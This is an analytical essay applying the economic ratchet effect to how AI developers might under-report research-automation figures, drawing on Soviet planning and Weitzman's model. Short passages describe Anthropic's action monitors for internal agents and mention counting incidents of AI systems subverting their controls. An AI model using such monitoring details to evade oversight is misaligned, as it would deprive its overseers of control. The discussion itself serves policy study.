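# The ratchet effect in repeated reporting of AI research automation

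## What AI developers report about automated research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on it. A regulator might respond to a high figure this year by imposing heavier obligations next year, such as audits, security measures, staffing rules or limits on training. A developer that expects this response has a reason to report a low figure now, regardless of how much of its research is automated. Economists call this incentive the ratchet effect and have studied it in Soviet planning, regulated utilities and private firms. No known law sets an AI developer's obligations each year based on the automation it reports, so for AI the ratchet effect remains a prediction about rules that people have proposed or could write.

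Outsiders depend on developers for these figures because public tests cannot supply them. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites the CORE-Bench test, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Such scores do not show how much faster researchers at AI companies now work, and Anthropic concluded that only direct evidence from inside those companies can show this.

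### Levels and acceleration

Developers can report automation levels and acceleration. An automation level is a rating of how much of a piece of research AI does, from no involvement to full autonomy. Acceleration is how many times faster a developer makes AI progress with AI than it would without it. With an acceleration of 2, a developer makes progress in six months that would take a year without AI.

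A high level does not guarantee much acceleration, and some simple arithmetic explains why. Let AI speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor *u*, and let the rest take as long as before. If the pieces have to follow one another, the acceleration is

$$A = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}$$

If AI is involved in 90% of the work and makes that part one and a half times as fast, *A* is about 1.4. If AI makes the same 90% ten times as fast, *A* is about 5.3. If half of the work stays at human speed, *A* cannot exceed 2, however fast the other half becomes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used similar reasoning about bottlenecks to work out what Anthropic's reported code output implies about its researchers' productivity. He presented the assumptions as his own and noted that colleagues at METR disagree with them.

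The formula treats research as a fixed list of jobs. In practice, researchers shift towards tasks that have become easier, and they try more ideas when each takes less effort. They also wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, and faster coding doesn't increase the supply of chips. Estimates of how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress therefore differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety research group, puts that requirement at roughly a fortyfold speed-up of each worker and argues that it is far too high. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and takes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to imply about eightfold.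 Two people could therefore accept the same staff survey and disagree completely about whether a doubling is near, because a fourfold uplift is quite close to fivefold but far from fortyfold.

Developers can also measure acceleration from their models' results. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, and then compares how fast scores grew before and after a chosen date. The result depends heavily on that date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures newsletter article about the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives growth of 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 gives 15.7 points before and 67.4 after, a ratio of 4.28. Both ratios come from Anthropic's own estimates. Neither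 is enough to show acceleration in the sense used here, because growth can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, such as a burst of spending on chips.

Anyone who wants to attach obligations to these measures has to choose between automation levels and acceleration, and developers would respond differently to each. Under a rule tied to automation levels, the easiest way for a developer to lower its figure is to reclassify its work. Levels depend on who gives directions and who approves the result, so an extra human sign-off might lower a rating while the AI system does exactly what it did before. Under a rule tied to acceleration, developers would have reason to contest the baseline rate of progress and whether AI caused the speedup. A developer can comply honestly with a level rule by keeping people closely involved, which a regulator worried about oversight would welcome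 even if progress ran just as fast. To comply honestly with an acceleration rule, it would have to slow down, or at least stop using AI to get faster.

### Anthropic's index

The most detailed public series so far measures levels of automation. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic calls the first measure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype.

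Anthropic's index takes its scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database American economists use to look up the tasks that make up about a thousand occupations. O\*NET's entries are too broad for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore made its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with items as specific as watching a training run and catching faults as they appear, and rated each task from 0 to 5. The index labels these ratings AL0 to AL5.

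| Level | Epoch AI's label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and checks everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
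| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and asked for better methods. It also pointed out that building a trend on the list is difficult because nobody knows which of the tasks AI must take over before research speeds up dramatically, and future systems may skip some of them. For example, an AI system that passes its results straight to other AI systems has little need to write a memo summarising them.

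Anthropic used the scale to rate its own research and engineering work from internal records, including Slack messages, and calculated the share of work at each level. Its own models did most of the rating. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which is consistent with Mint's figures.

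The share of work at AL4 jumped from 1% to 26%, but a share above a cut-off can climb quickly when a lot of work sits just below it. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or higher and 26% is at AL4, then about 64% is at AL3, one step short of "leads". A modest change in how engineers hand tasks to Claude could move much of that work to AL4. A developer with a reason to want a lower number could use the same sensitivity to reduce it. Definitions of the top level also differ. Epoch AI's fifth level allows a little human involvement, while Anthropic's, as Mint describes it, has the system find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution with no human involved. Work in which a person barely takes part could therefore count as autonomous on Epoch AI's scale but only as "led" on Anthropic's.

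Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself named two weaknesses in the figure. The industry has no standard method, and using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems produced is risky. Both weaknesses become more serious when the figure is reported repeatedly. If Anthropic replaces the model that does the rating between editions, the index could change even if the work has not. Without a shared method, 26% at two companies may not mean the same thing, which would make it awkward to hold both to one standard.

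The post also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. Soni adds that these shares are conservative, because Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A regulator could turn such a share into an obligation as easily as the headline figure, by making last year's share of safety computing next year's minimum.

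Developers could report many things besides an index of levels. One is the capital share of their research budget, the part spent on machines rather than people. This share should rise as AI takes over work from staff, and an accountant can check it more easily than a rating. Another is a record of how researchers divide their time, which would show them moving from writing code to reviewing it. A third is a count of incidents in which AI systems subverted their controls. This would measure danger more directly than the other two, but developers might find it the most uncomfortable to publish.

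Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and has suggested that other laboratories do the same. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor the measurements from inside the company. The ratchet effect requires repeated reporting because it depends on earlier figures influencing later ones. When Anthropic introduced the measurements, it described them as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development, and said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

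### What METR found when it looked

METR has examined Anthropic's claims about automated research more closely than any other outside group. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its first review of 2026 covered Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

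In May METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially well before automating it fully. Because levels and acceleration are different measures, a company can truthfully report that no work is fully automated while its progress is accelerating.

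METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that came in after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. So in the February episode, the company offered thin evidence for a conclusion that METR shared, but was not caught reporting a false figure. Readers could check little of that evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic leaned substantially on unpublished material, including internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself.

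In a second, deeper round from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between that figure and the near-doubling of progress suggests that bottlenecks absorb most of the productivity gains or that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and probably some of each.

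The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace. Strictly, acceleration compares the current pace with what it would be now without AI's help, and the two measures can differ considerably. If the earlier pace is 1, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for just over half of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.45, and the acceleration is about 1.3. If AI accounts for all of it, the acceleration is 1.9. The earlier period already included some help from AI, which would raise the true figure.

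METR also cautioned that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not for messier work. Chan and Huamani report a further caveat from METR, that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look larger than it was. METR raised this as a possibility and did not find that it had happened.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going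 faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is respectable, and it would apply equally to redactions in a report on which obligations depended.

### What depends on the figures now

The clearest link between a reported figure and a later duty is in the companies' own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, and one of its thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning a sustained doubling of the pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, with an interval that runs from well below 2 to well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy. In its *Review of the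 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

Under this arrangement, a higher figure can change what Anthropic must do. But the company takes the measurement, interprets it and decides the consequence, and it can amend the rule, as it did in February 2026. The new policy, in force from 24 February, relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps and drops an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.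 A developer that can soften the consequence of a high figure has less reason to fear reporting one, which weakens both the ratchet and the safeguard.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable pair of thresholds for AI self-improvement. The lower one, "High", applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it calls for stronger security. The upper one, "Critical", applies if OpenAI has a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it develops new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

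In the ratchet that economists describe, each year's result raises the next year's standard, whereas thresholds like these concentrate the incentive at one point. Under a rule that starts at 2, reporting an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.2 makes no difference, but reporting 2.1 instead of 1.9 could matter a great deal to the developer.

Public law has so far based developers' obligations on quantities other than reported automation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which would include use for automated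 research. A high automation figure in such a summary does not raise the developer's obligations for the following year. However, a threshold that a company adopts voluntarily can acquire legal force indirectly, because the Act lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The company may still revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. No known provision of New York's RAISE Act, or of the Illinois law on frontier AI, makes later obligations depend on reported automation either.

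The European Union's AI Act also initially classifies models by computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can assess how far developers have automated their research. An assessment adds no obligations for anyone, but it could provide evidence for a later rule that adds some.

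*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework proposed in the United States in October 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer view of the practice while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes its relationship with developers. Disclosure would be about equally burdensome whether the reported figure is high or low. But the consequences of reporting a high figure would depend on what officials do with it, and a developer filing its first report would have to guess what that would be.

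## The ratchet effect in planned economies

Economists first noticed the ratchet effect in Soviet factories, where planners routinely raised a factory's output target after a good year. Factory managers therefore had less guessing to do than AI developers about how others would respond to good results. Economists later modeled the manager's problem mathematically.

### Planning from the achieved level

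Each Soviet enterprise had an annual plan that set its output target. According to Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, managers who met the target received a bonus of 40 to 60% of their monthly salary, and more if they exceeded it. Targets were usually high relative to the factory's capacity and supplies, so managers could not count on the bonus.

The planners did not know how much a factory could produce. They estimated it from what the factory had produced before and added an allowance for rising productivity, a method known as planning "from the achieved level". A factory that beat its target therefore got a higher one the next year, without a matching increase in materials. Exceeding the plan brought a larger bonus that year but made it harder to earn any bonus later.

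Tony Cliff's *Russia*, a Marxist critique of the Soviet economy, cites an example from the Soviet press. In 1954 the Kornevskii Silicate Brick Plant cut the time its bricks spent in the autoclave, a pressurised steam oven, to 9.8 hours, compared with an industry average of 12.4. The planners set the plant's 1955 target at 9.7 hours. The plant then had trouble getting raw materials, missed its plan for the first quarter and joined the lagging enterprises, although it was still getting more out of its equipment than other plants of its kind. Because the planners had built the whole improvement into the new target and asked for slightly more, the manager had no room for a late delivery.

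### How managers responded

Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) draws on interviews with former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons, and on published Soviet material. He did the research for a Harvard project on Soviet society funded by the US Air Force. Two chapters deal with the "safety factor", the slack that a manager kept in reserve in case something went wrong. This slack included production targets below what the factory could make and more supplies than it needed.

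Managers got much of this slack by bargaining before the plan was final, sometimes with help from the people who were supposed to watch them. One of Berliner's informants, whom Cliff quotes, said that the factory's Communist Party secretary helped the director get as low a plan as possible, then pressed the director to fulfil it once it was settled. Both positions made sense because the secretary's standing depended on the factory's success. The head of planning at another enterprise asked why he should "go in for charity" by telling his superiors what the plant could produce.

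Managers tended not to exceed their targets even when they could. According to Linz, they could save spare materials for the next target or trade them to other firms for cash or favours. They could also make extra goods, leave them out of their reports, and store them or sell them unofficially. Shortages made these trades attractive, and managers ran little risk of detection or punishment. Planners could not tell whether a factory had produced less than it could or had hidden part of its output.

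Managers could also use new equipment to stay ahead of their targets. Extra capacity did not count towards a factory's targets until a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way. Managers kept asking for investment, which was easy when the enterprise did not have to cover its costs from sales. They were much less keen on improvements that would affect the plan straight away. Planners added the expected savings from a new technique to the factory's next target, and the manager was penalised if he missed it. Cliff quotes the Party secretary for the Moscow region complaining that many managers were clinging to obsolete equipment.

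Inspectors from the Ministry of State Control had no stake in a factory's success and might have found some of the hidden capacity. But the ministry lacked technical specialists. One inspector sent to a dairy enterprise knew nothing about dairies and admitted that the staff "twisted me around their fingers".

This evidence has obvious biases. People who had left the Soviet Union had reasons to describe it unfavourably, and Cliff chose examples that made its planning look irrational. But many of his examples come from Soviet newspapers and officials, who were if anything inclined to blame managers for the planners' mistakes. The two kinds of source agree on what managers did, but give little idea of how much output the country lost as a result, or how much of that loss came from the way planners set targets.

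### Weitzman's model

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs higher rewards today against harder targets in later years. In a simple version of the model, a factory produces $y_t$ in year $t$ against a target of $T_t$. The manager earns a bonus of $b$ for each unit above the target and loses $b$ for each unit below it:

$$B_t = b(y_t - T_t)$$

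The planner then moves the target part of the way towards what the factory produced:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \lambda(y_t - T_t)$$

The updating weight, $\lambda$, is the share of the gap between the current target and this year's output that the planner closes when setting next year's target. If $\lambda$ is 0, the target never moves, and if it is 1, next year's target equals this year's output. The manager's discount rate, $\rho$, is the yearly rate at which he values future bonuses less than present ones, so a rouble next year is worth $1/(1+\rho)$ roubles to him today.

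Suppose that he produces one extra unit this year and leaves his output in every later year unchanged. He earns $b$ immediately, and next year's target is higher by $\lambda$. In the following year the planner starts from this higher target but sees the same output as before, so part of the increase drops out and $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ remains. The increase keeps shrinking in the same proportion. After $k$ years the target is higher than it would have been by

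$$\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}$$

Each unit added to a target costs the manager $b$. To find what the extra unit costs him in total, discount each year's loss and add them up. Each loss is worth $(1-\lambda)/(1+\rho)$ times the one before, so the sum is a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{b\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}}{(1+\rho)^k} = b\,\frac{\lambda}{\rho+\lambda}$$

Subtracting this from the immediate bonus gives the net reward for the extra unit:

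$$b - b\,\frac{\lambda}{\rho+\lambda} = b\,\frac{\rho}{\rho+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the net reward is $0.1/0.6$ of the bonus, or one sixth. If the bonus is 60 roubles a unit, the manager keeps the equivalent of 10. The other 50 go like this:

| Years after the extra unit | Rise in the target (units) | Bonus lost (roubles) | Value of the loss today (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
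| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3.75 | 2.6 |
| All later years together | 0.0625 | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| Total | 1 | 60 | 50 |

Before discounting, the manager pays back the whole bonus. The bonus for the extra unit works like an interest-free loan of 60 roubles, and he gains only because he has the money early. A manager who cared equally about all years would gain nothing, however small the updating weight. A patient manager therefore has more reason to hold back than an impatient one. Even slow updating, with a weight of 0.1, halves the reward when $\rho$ is still 0.1.

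The manager will keep producing until the effort of making another unit outweighs what it earns him. If he would need 1 rouble to make up for the effort of the first unit, 2 for the second and so on, he will produce 60 units when targets are fixed and 10 under the ratchet. Setting every target 20 units higher, with the same $\lambda$, would make him poorer but would not change his output, because one more unit would still earn him the same amount. Weitzman's model includes random events, but in this version they don't affect his output either, because an extra unit raises later targets by the same amount in a good year as in a bad one.

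The planner could get the manager back to 60 units by raising the bonus sixfold, to 360 roubles, but only if the manager believed that $\lambda$ would stay at 0.5. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that Weitzman takes the updating rule as given and does not ask whether it is best for the planner. Real planners were less predictable than a formula. According to Cliff, the Soviet newspaper Izvestia reported that the production plan of one Baku plant changed 15 times in 1954.

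The calculation also assumes that the manager stays in his job indefinitely, but many Soviet directors did not. Cliff cites studies from 1934 and 1936 in which 25 to 35% of directors had been in their posts for less than a year, and only 3 to 8% for more than five years. If a manager has a 30% chance of leaving each year and his successor inherits the harder targets, the extra unit costs him about 28 roubles in future bonuses instead of 50, so he keeps 32 of the 60. Frequent moves would have weakened the ratchet considerably, but Cliff also blames them for managers' neglect of repairs.

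The simple formula leaves out the large payment Soviet managers received for reaching the target at all. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) studies a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target plus a reward for exceeding it. It shows that, contrary to the conventional view, such a manager understates capacity only under certain conditions. The fixed bonus might change his behaviour in two ways. If he is one unit short of the target, holding back costs him perhaps half a month's salary, so he will probably produce the unit and accept a harder target next year. Once he has reached the target, the same bonus gives him a reason to stop, because a higher target could cost him the whole payment next year. Bain and colleagues also found that planners can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average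 capacity is growing, so adjusting targets to results has some value to planners.

### What counts as a ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is the incentive to hold back or under-report because a good result now makes later standards harder to meet. A higher target is not always harder to meet. If a factory gets a new machine and the planner raises its target by exactly what the machine can produce, the manager is no worse off. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers' and executives' targets, therefore looks for the effect in how past performance changes the perceived difficulty of targets.

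The ratchet effect can arise even if the manager doesn't start out knowing more than the planner. Bhaskar (2013), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, analyses a job whose difficulty neither employer nor worker knows at first. If the worker secretly slacks off and produces little, the employer may conclude that the job is hard and offer easier terms next time. The worker knows that slacking caused part of the shortfall, and benefits from the employer's mistake.

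People have reasons other than the ratchet effect to hold back or distort a figure. An incentive that would remain even if next year's standard did not depend on this year's result does not come from the ratchet effect.

A manager who reports five tonnes that his factory never made, in order to collect this year's bonus, has an ordinary one-period reason to misreport. He would collect the same bonus if the planners had already fixed next year's target. At 60 roubles a tonne, the lie would earn him 300 roubles without the ratchet. With the same values of $\lambda$ and $\rho$, the ratchet reduces that gain by the equivalent of 250 roubles, because the invented tonnes raise later targets, which he has to meet with real output.

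A fixed threshold can also make people hold back. If a labour inspectorate checks every firm with at least 50 workers, an owner may stop hiring at 49. She would do the same if the inspectorate discarded its records every year, because the cut-off stays at 50 however many people she employs now. If a firm that once reached 50 remained subject to inspection permanently, part of her reason for staying small would be that this year's headcount affects her duties in later years. That part would disappear if each year's duties depended only on that year's headcount.

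The ratchet effect arises when future targets depend on current results, even if targets can fall as well as rise. Weitzman's rule produces the effect although it lets targets fall after a bad year. People often use "ratchet" for any rule that keeps getting stricter, but a rule that tightens on a fixed schedule does not create the same incentive. If a government announces that a limit on factory smoke will fall by 5% a year for ten years, a factory that could easily run far below the limit has no reason to hide this, because its current emissions do not affect future limits. A rule that responds to results and never loosens can be much harsher than Weitzman's. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5 for increases and that targets never fall. A manager who beats his target by one unit, then returns to his old output, gains 60 roubles once and loses 30 every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%,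 those losses are worth 300 roubles today.

The ratchet effect is distinct from Goodhart's law, though both involve targets that change behaviour. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. For example, a factory whose plan counts tonnes may make its products needlessly heavy, even if its target never changes. The ratchet effect can occur even when the measure is good. If tonnes were exactly what the country needed and the planners counted them correctly, a manager would still have a reason to produce fewer this year to keep next year's target down.

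By this test, only some of Soviet managers' behavior came from the ratchet. Linz describes over-ordering of supplies as a response to rising targets, but unreliable deliveries and the planning calendar would have given managers reasons to hoard even under fixed targets. According to Cliff, factories had to request their supplies for the coming year in July and August, but their production plans might not arrive until November, so they asked for more than they expected to need. Unreported output is a mixed case, because a manager could sell it privately as well as keep it from the planners. The ratchet is clearest when a manager could exceed his target and earn a larger bonus but chooses not to.

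During perestroika, the economic reforms of the 1980s, Soviet policymakers lengthened the plan period to five years to remove the ratchet's pressure. Linz reports that this did not end the effect. Managers still depended on their suppliers to meet the plan, and their bonuses still depended mainly on meeting annual output targets.

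## Why early reports would be too low and later ones too smooth

A Soviet manager who wanted to keep next year's target down had to produce less or hide output. An AI developer whose obligations depended on its own reports would have an easier option, because it could underreport its automation while still using all of it. No regulator sets obligations this way today, so the numbers below are invented, and the results are predictions about what developers would have an incentive to report if one did.

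Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) distinguishes the ratchet from an earlier problem. Before planners set a target, a factory manager had a reason to understate what his factory could make. Planners could at least compare his earlier claims with what the factory produced. A regulator that relies on a developer's own index has only that index, so the same figure is both the developer's claim about itself and the result that counts towards next year's standard.

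### From output to reports

Suppose that automation is a percentage, such as the share of research work that AI leads, and that the regulator measures obligations in points on the same scale. In year $t$ the developer has obligations of $O_t$ and reports a figure of $r_t$. The regulator then moves the obligations part of the way towards the report, just as the planner moved the factory's target:

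$$O_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)O_t + \lambda r_t$$

If obligations stand at 20 points, the developer reports 30 and the updating weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, next year's obligations are 25 points.

Each point of obligation costs the developer $c$ a year in audits, security, extra staff or lost training time. Each point it reports earns it $v$, because investors, customers and recruits like to see a company at the front. Misreporting has a cost too. Someone has to construct a classification that will survive questions, employees may object, and an auditor may find out. Let misreporting by $m$ points cost

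$$\frac{k}{2}m^2$$

Because the penalty grows with the square of the departure, large departures are penalized far more than small ones. That seems roughly right for a figure based on judgement, since a developer can defend a strict reading of "AI leads" much more easily for a few borderline projects than for half its research.

One more point in today's report raises next year's obligations by $\lambda$, the following year's by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. The increases fade exactly as they did in Weitzman's factory, so the same sum gives their present value, with $c$ in place of the bonus:

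$$F = \frac{c\lambda}{\rho+\lambda}$$

$F$ is the future cost of a higher report. A developer that understates by $m$ points saves $Fm$ in later obligations, gives up $vm$ in prestige and investment, and pays the cost of misreporting. Its net gain is

$$(F-v)m - \frac{k}{2}m^2$$

Each further point of understatement is worth $F-v$ and adds about $km$ to the cost of misreporting. The developer does best by stopping where the two are equal:

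$$m = \frac{\dfrac{c\lambda}{\rho+\lambda}-v}{k}$$

Suppose $c$ is \$1 million a year, $\lambda = 0.5$, the discount rate $\rho = 0.1$, $v$ is \$0.2 million and $k = 0.1$. Misreporting by one point then costs \$50,000, and misreporting by ten points costs \$5 million. The future cost of a higher report is about \$833,000 a point, and the developer understates by 6.3 points. If its true figure is 30, it reports 23.7.

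The formula for the understatement doesn't include the true figure, so a developer at 60 would also understate by 6.3 points. If its automation rose and fell over the years, its reports would stay 6.3 points below the true figure, and the regulator would measure every change in points correctly despite having the level wrong. In *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders*, Acharya and Lambrecht (2015) likewise note that companies that cut production by a constant amount don't make their output any smoother. The model needs something more than a steady ratchet to explain reports that are too smooth, or that grow when nothing has changed.

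A developer could also lower its figure honestly, by using less AI in its research. Suppose that doing so by $n$ points costs $(h/2)n^2$, where $h$ is ten times as large as $k$ because slower research is a serious loss to a company in a race. The developer would cut its real automation by about 0.6 of a point and still underreport by 6.3 points. The rule would therefore do little for a regulator that wants to slow automation, since it would mostly change the reported figures. These proportions depend on the invented costs, and a developer that considered misreporting very dangerous would achieve more of the reduction by actually using less AI.

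### Four reports on a figure that never moves

The steady understatement of 6.3 points occurs under a rule that lasts forever. Suppose instead that the developer files four annual reports, its true automation stays at 30, and its obligations end one year after the third report. The first report then affects three years of obligations, the second two, the third one, and the fourth none.

For the first report, the future cost of an extra point is

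$$\frac{0.5}{1.1}+\frac{0.25}{1.1^2}+\frac{0.125}{1.1^3}\approx 0.755$$

Subtracting $v$ leaves 0.555, and dividing by $k$ gives an understatement of about 5.6 points. The figures for the other reports are calculated the same way, with fewer terms in the sum.

| Report | Future cost of one more point (\$ million) | Understatement (points) | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 5.6 | 30 | 24.4 |
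| 2 | 0.661 | 4.6 | 30 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 2.5 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 30 | 32.0 |

Anyone reading the four reports would conclude that automation had risen by nearly a third in three years and was accelerating, because the yearly increases are about 0.9, 2.1 and 4.5 points, each more than twice the one before. People watch for roughly this pattern as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but here it comes entirely from the approaching end of the rule. The last report is even higher than the true figure, because the developer has no more obligations to fear and rounds up until the prestige of another point is no longer worth the effort of defending it.

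The developer understates its first report most because an early figure stays in the standard for longest. Doing so saves it about \$4.2 million in later obligations and costs it \$2.6 million, made up of \$1.1 million in lost prestige and \$1.5 million for misreporting. The same understatement in the third report would save only about \$2.5 million, which is less than it would cost.

When true automation is rising, the reports exaggerate the rise. If the true figures were 30, 35, 40 and 45, the developer would report 24.4, 30.4, 37.5 and 47.0. The reported figure would grow by 92% while true automation grew by 50%. A government that used the series to judge the pace of automation would be too relaxed in the first two years and too alarmed in the last.

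This happens only if the developer can see the end coming. A law with an expiry date would be enough, and a widespread belief that the legislature was about to replace the scheme might be too. By contrast, if there is a constant 20% chance each year that the government abolishes all obligations for good, each future cost counts for less, and the understatement falls from 6.3 points to 3.7. It then stays at 3.7 for as long as the scheme survives, because the scheme's expected remaining life is the same every year.

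### Why the first figure matters most

Early reports could be too low even under a rule with no end in sight. The updating formula averages each report with an existing standard. When a scheme begins there may be no standard to average with, and the obvious starting point is whatever the developer reports first. An extra point in that report raises the next year's obligations by a full point, rather than by $\lambda$, and fades afterwards at the usual rate. Its future cost is

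$$\frac{c}{\rho+\lambda}$$

or \$1.67 million with the numbers used so far, twice the cost of a point in any later report. The developer would understate its first figure by 14.7 points and all the others by 6.3. With true automation at 30, it would report 15.3 in the first year and 23.7 in every year after that.

A cautious regulator who updates slowly makes the problem worse at the start. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a point in a later report costs \$0.5 million, but a point in the first costs \$5 million, because the regulator takes so long to move away from the opening standard. The formula gives an understatement of 48 points, which is impossible for a developer at 30, so the developer would report the lowest figure it could defend.

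Measurement methods are also loosest at the beginning. Without an agreed standard, a developer can choose a strict definition in good faith or because the result suits it, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. In the model, looser methods mean a lower $k$. If $k$ increased from 0.1 to 0.3 as auditors agreed on definitions, the understatement under a permanent rule would shrink from 6.3 points to 2.1, and the reported figure would rise from 23.7 to 27.9 while the developer's research stayed the same.

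In the model, publishing a figure before any rule exists hurts the developer only if it expects a later rule to use that figure as a starting point. A developer that expects no such rule has every reason to report the true figure or a higher one. The figures published so far don't show whether a company expects such a rule.

### A regulator who sees through the figures

A regulator who knew all five quantities in the formula could calculate the understatement and add it back, which would correct the obligations but would not make the reports candid.

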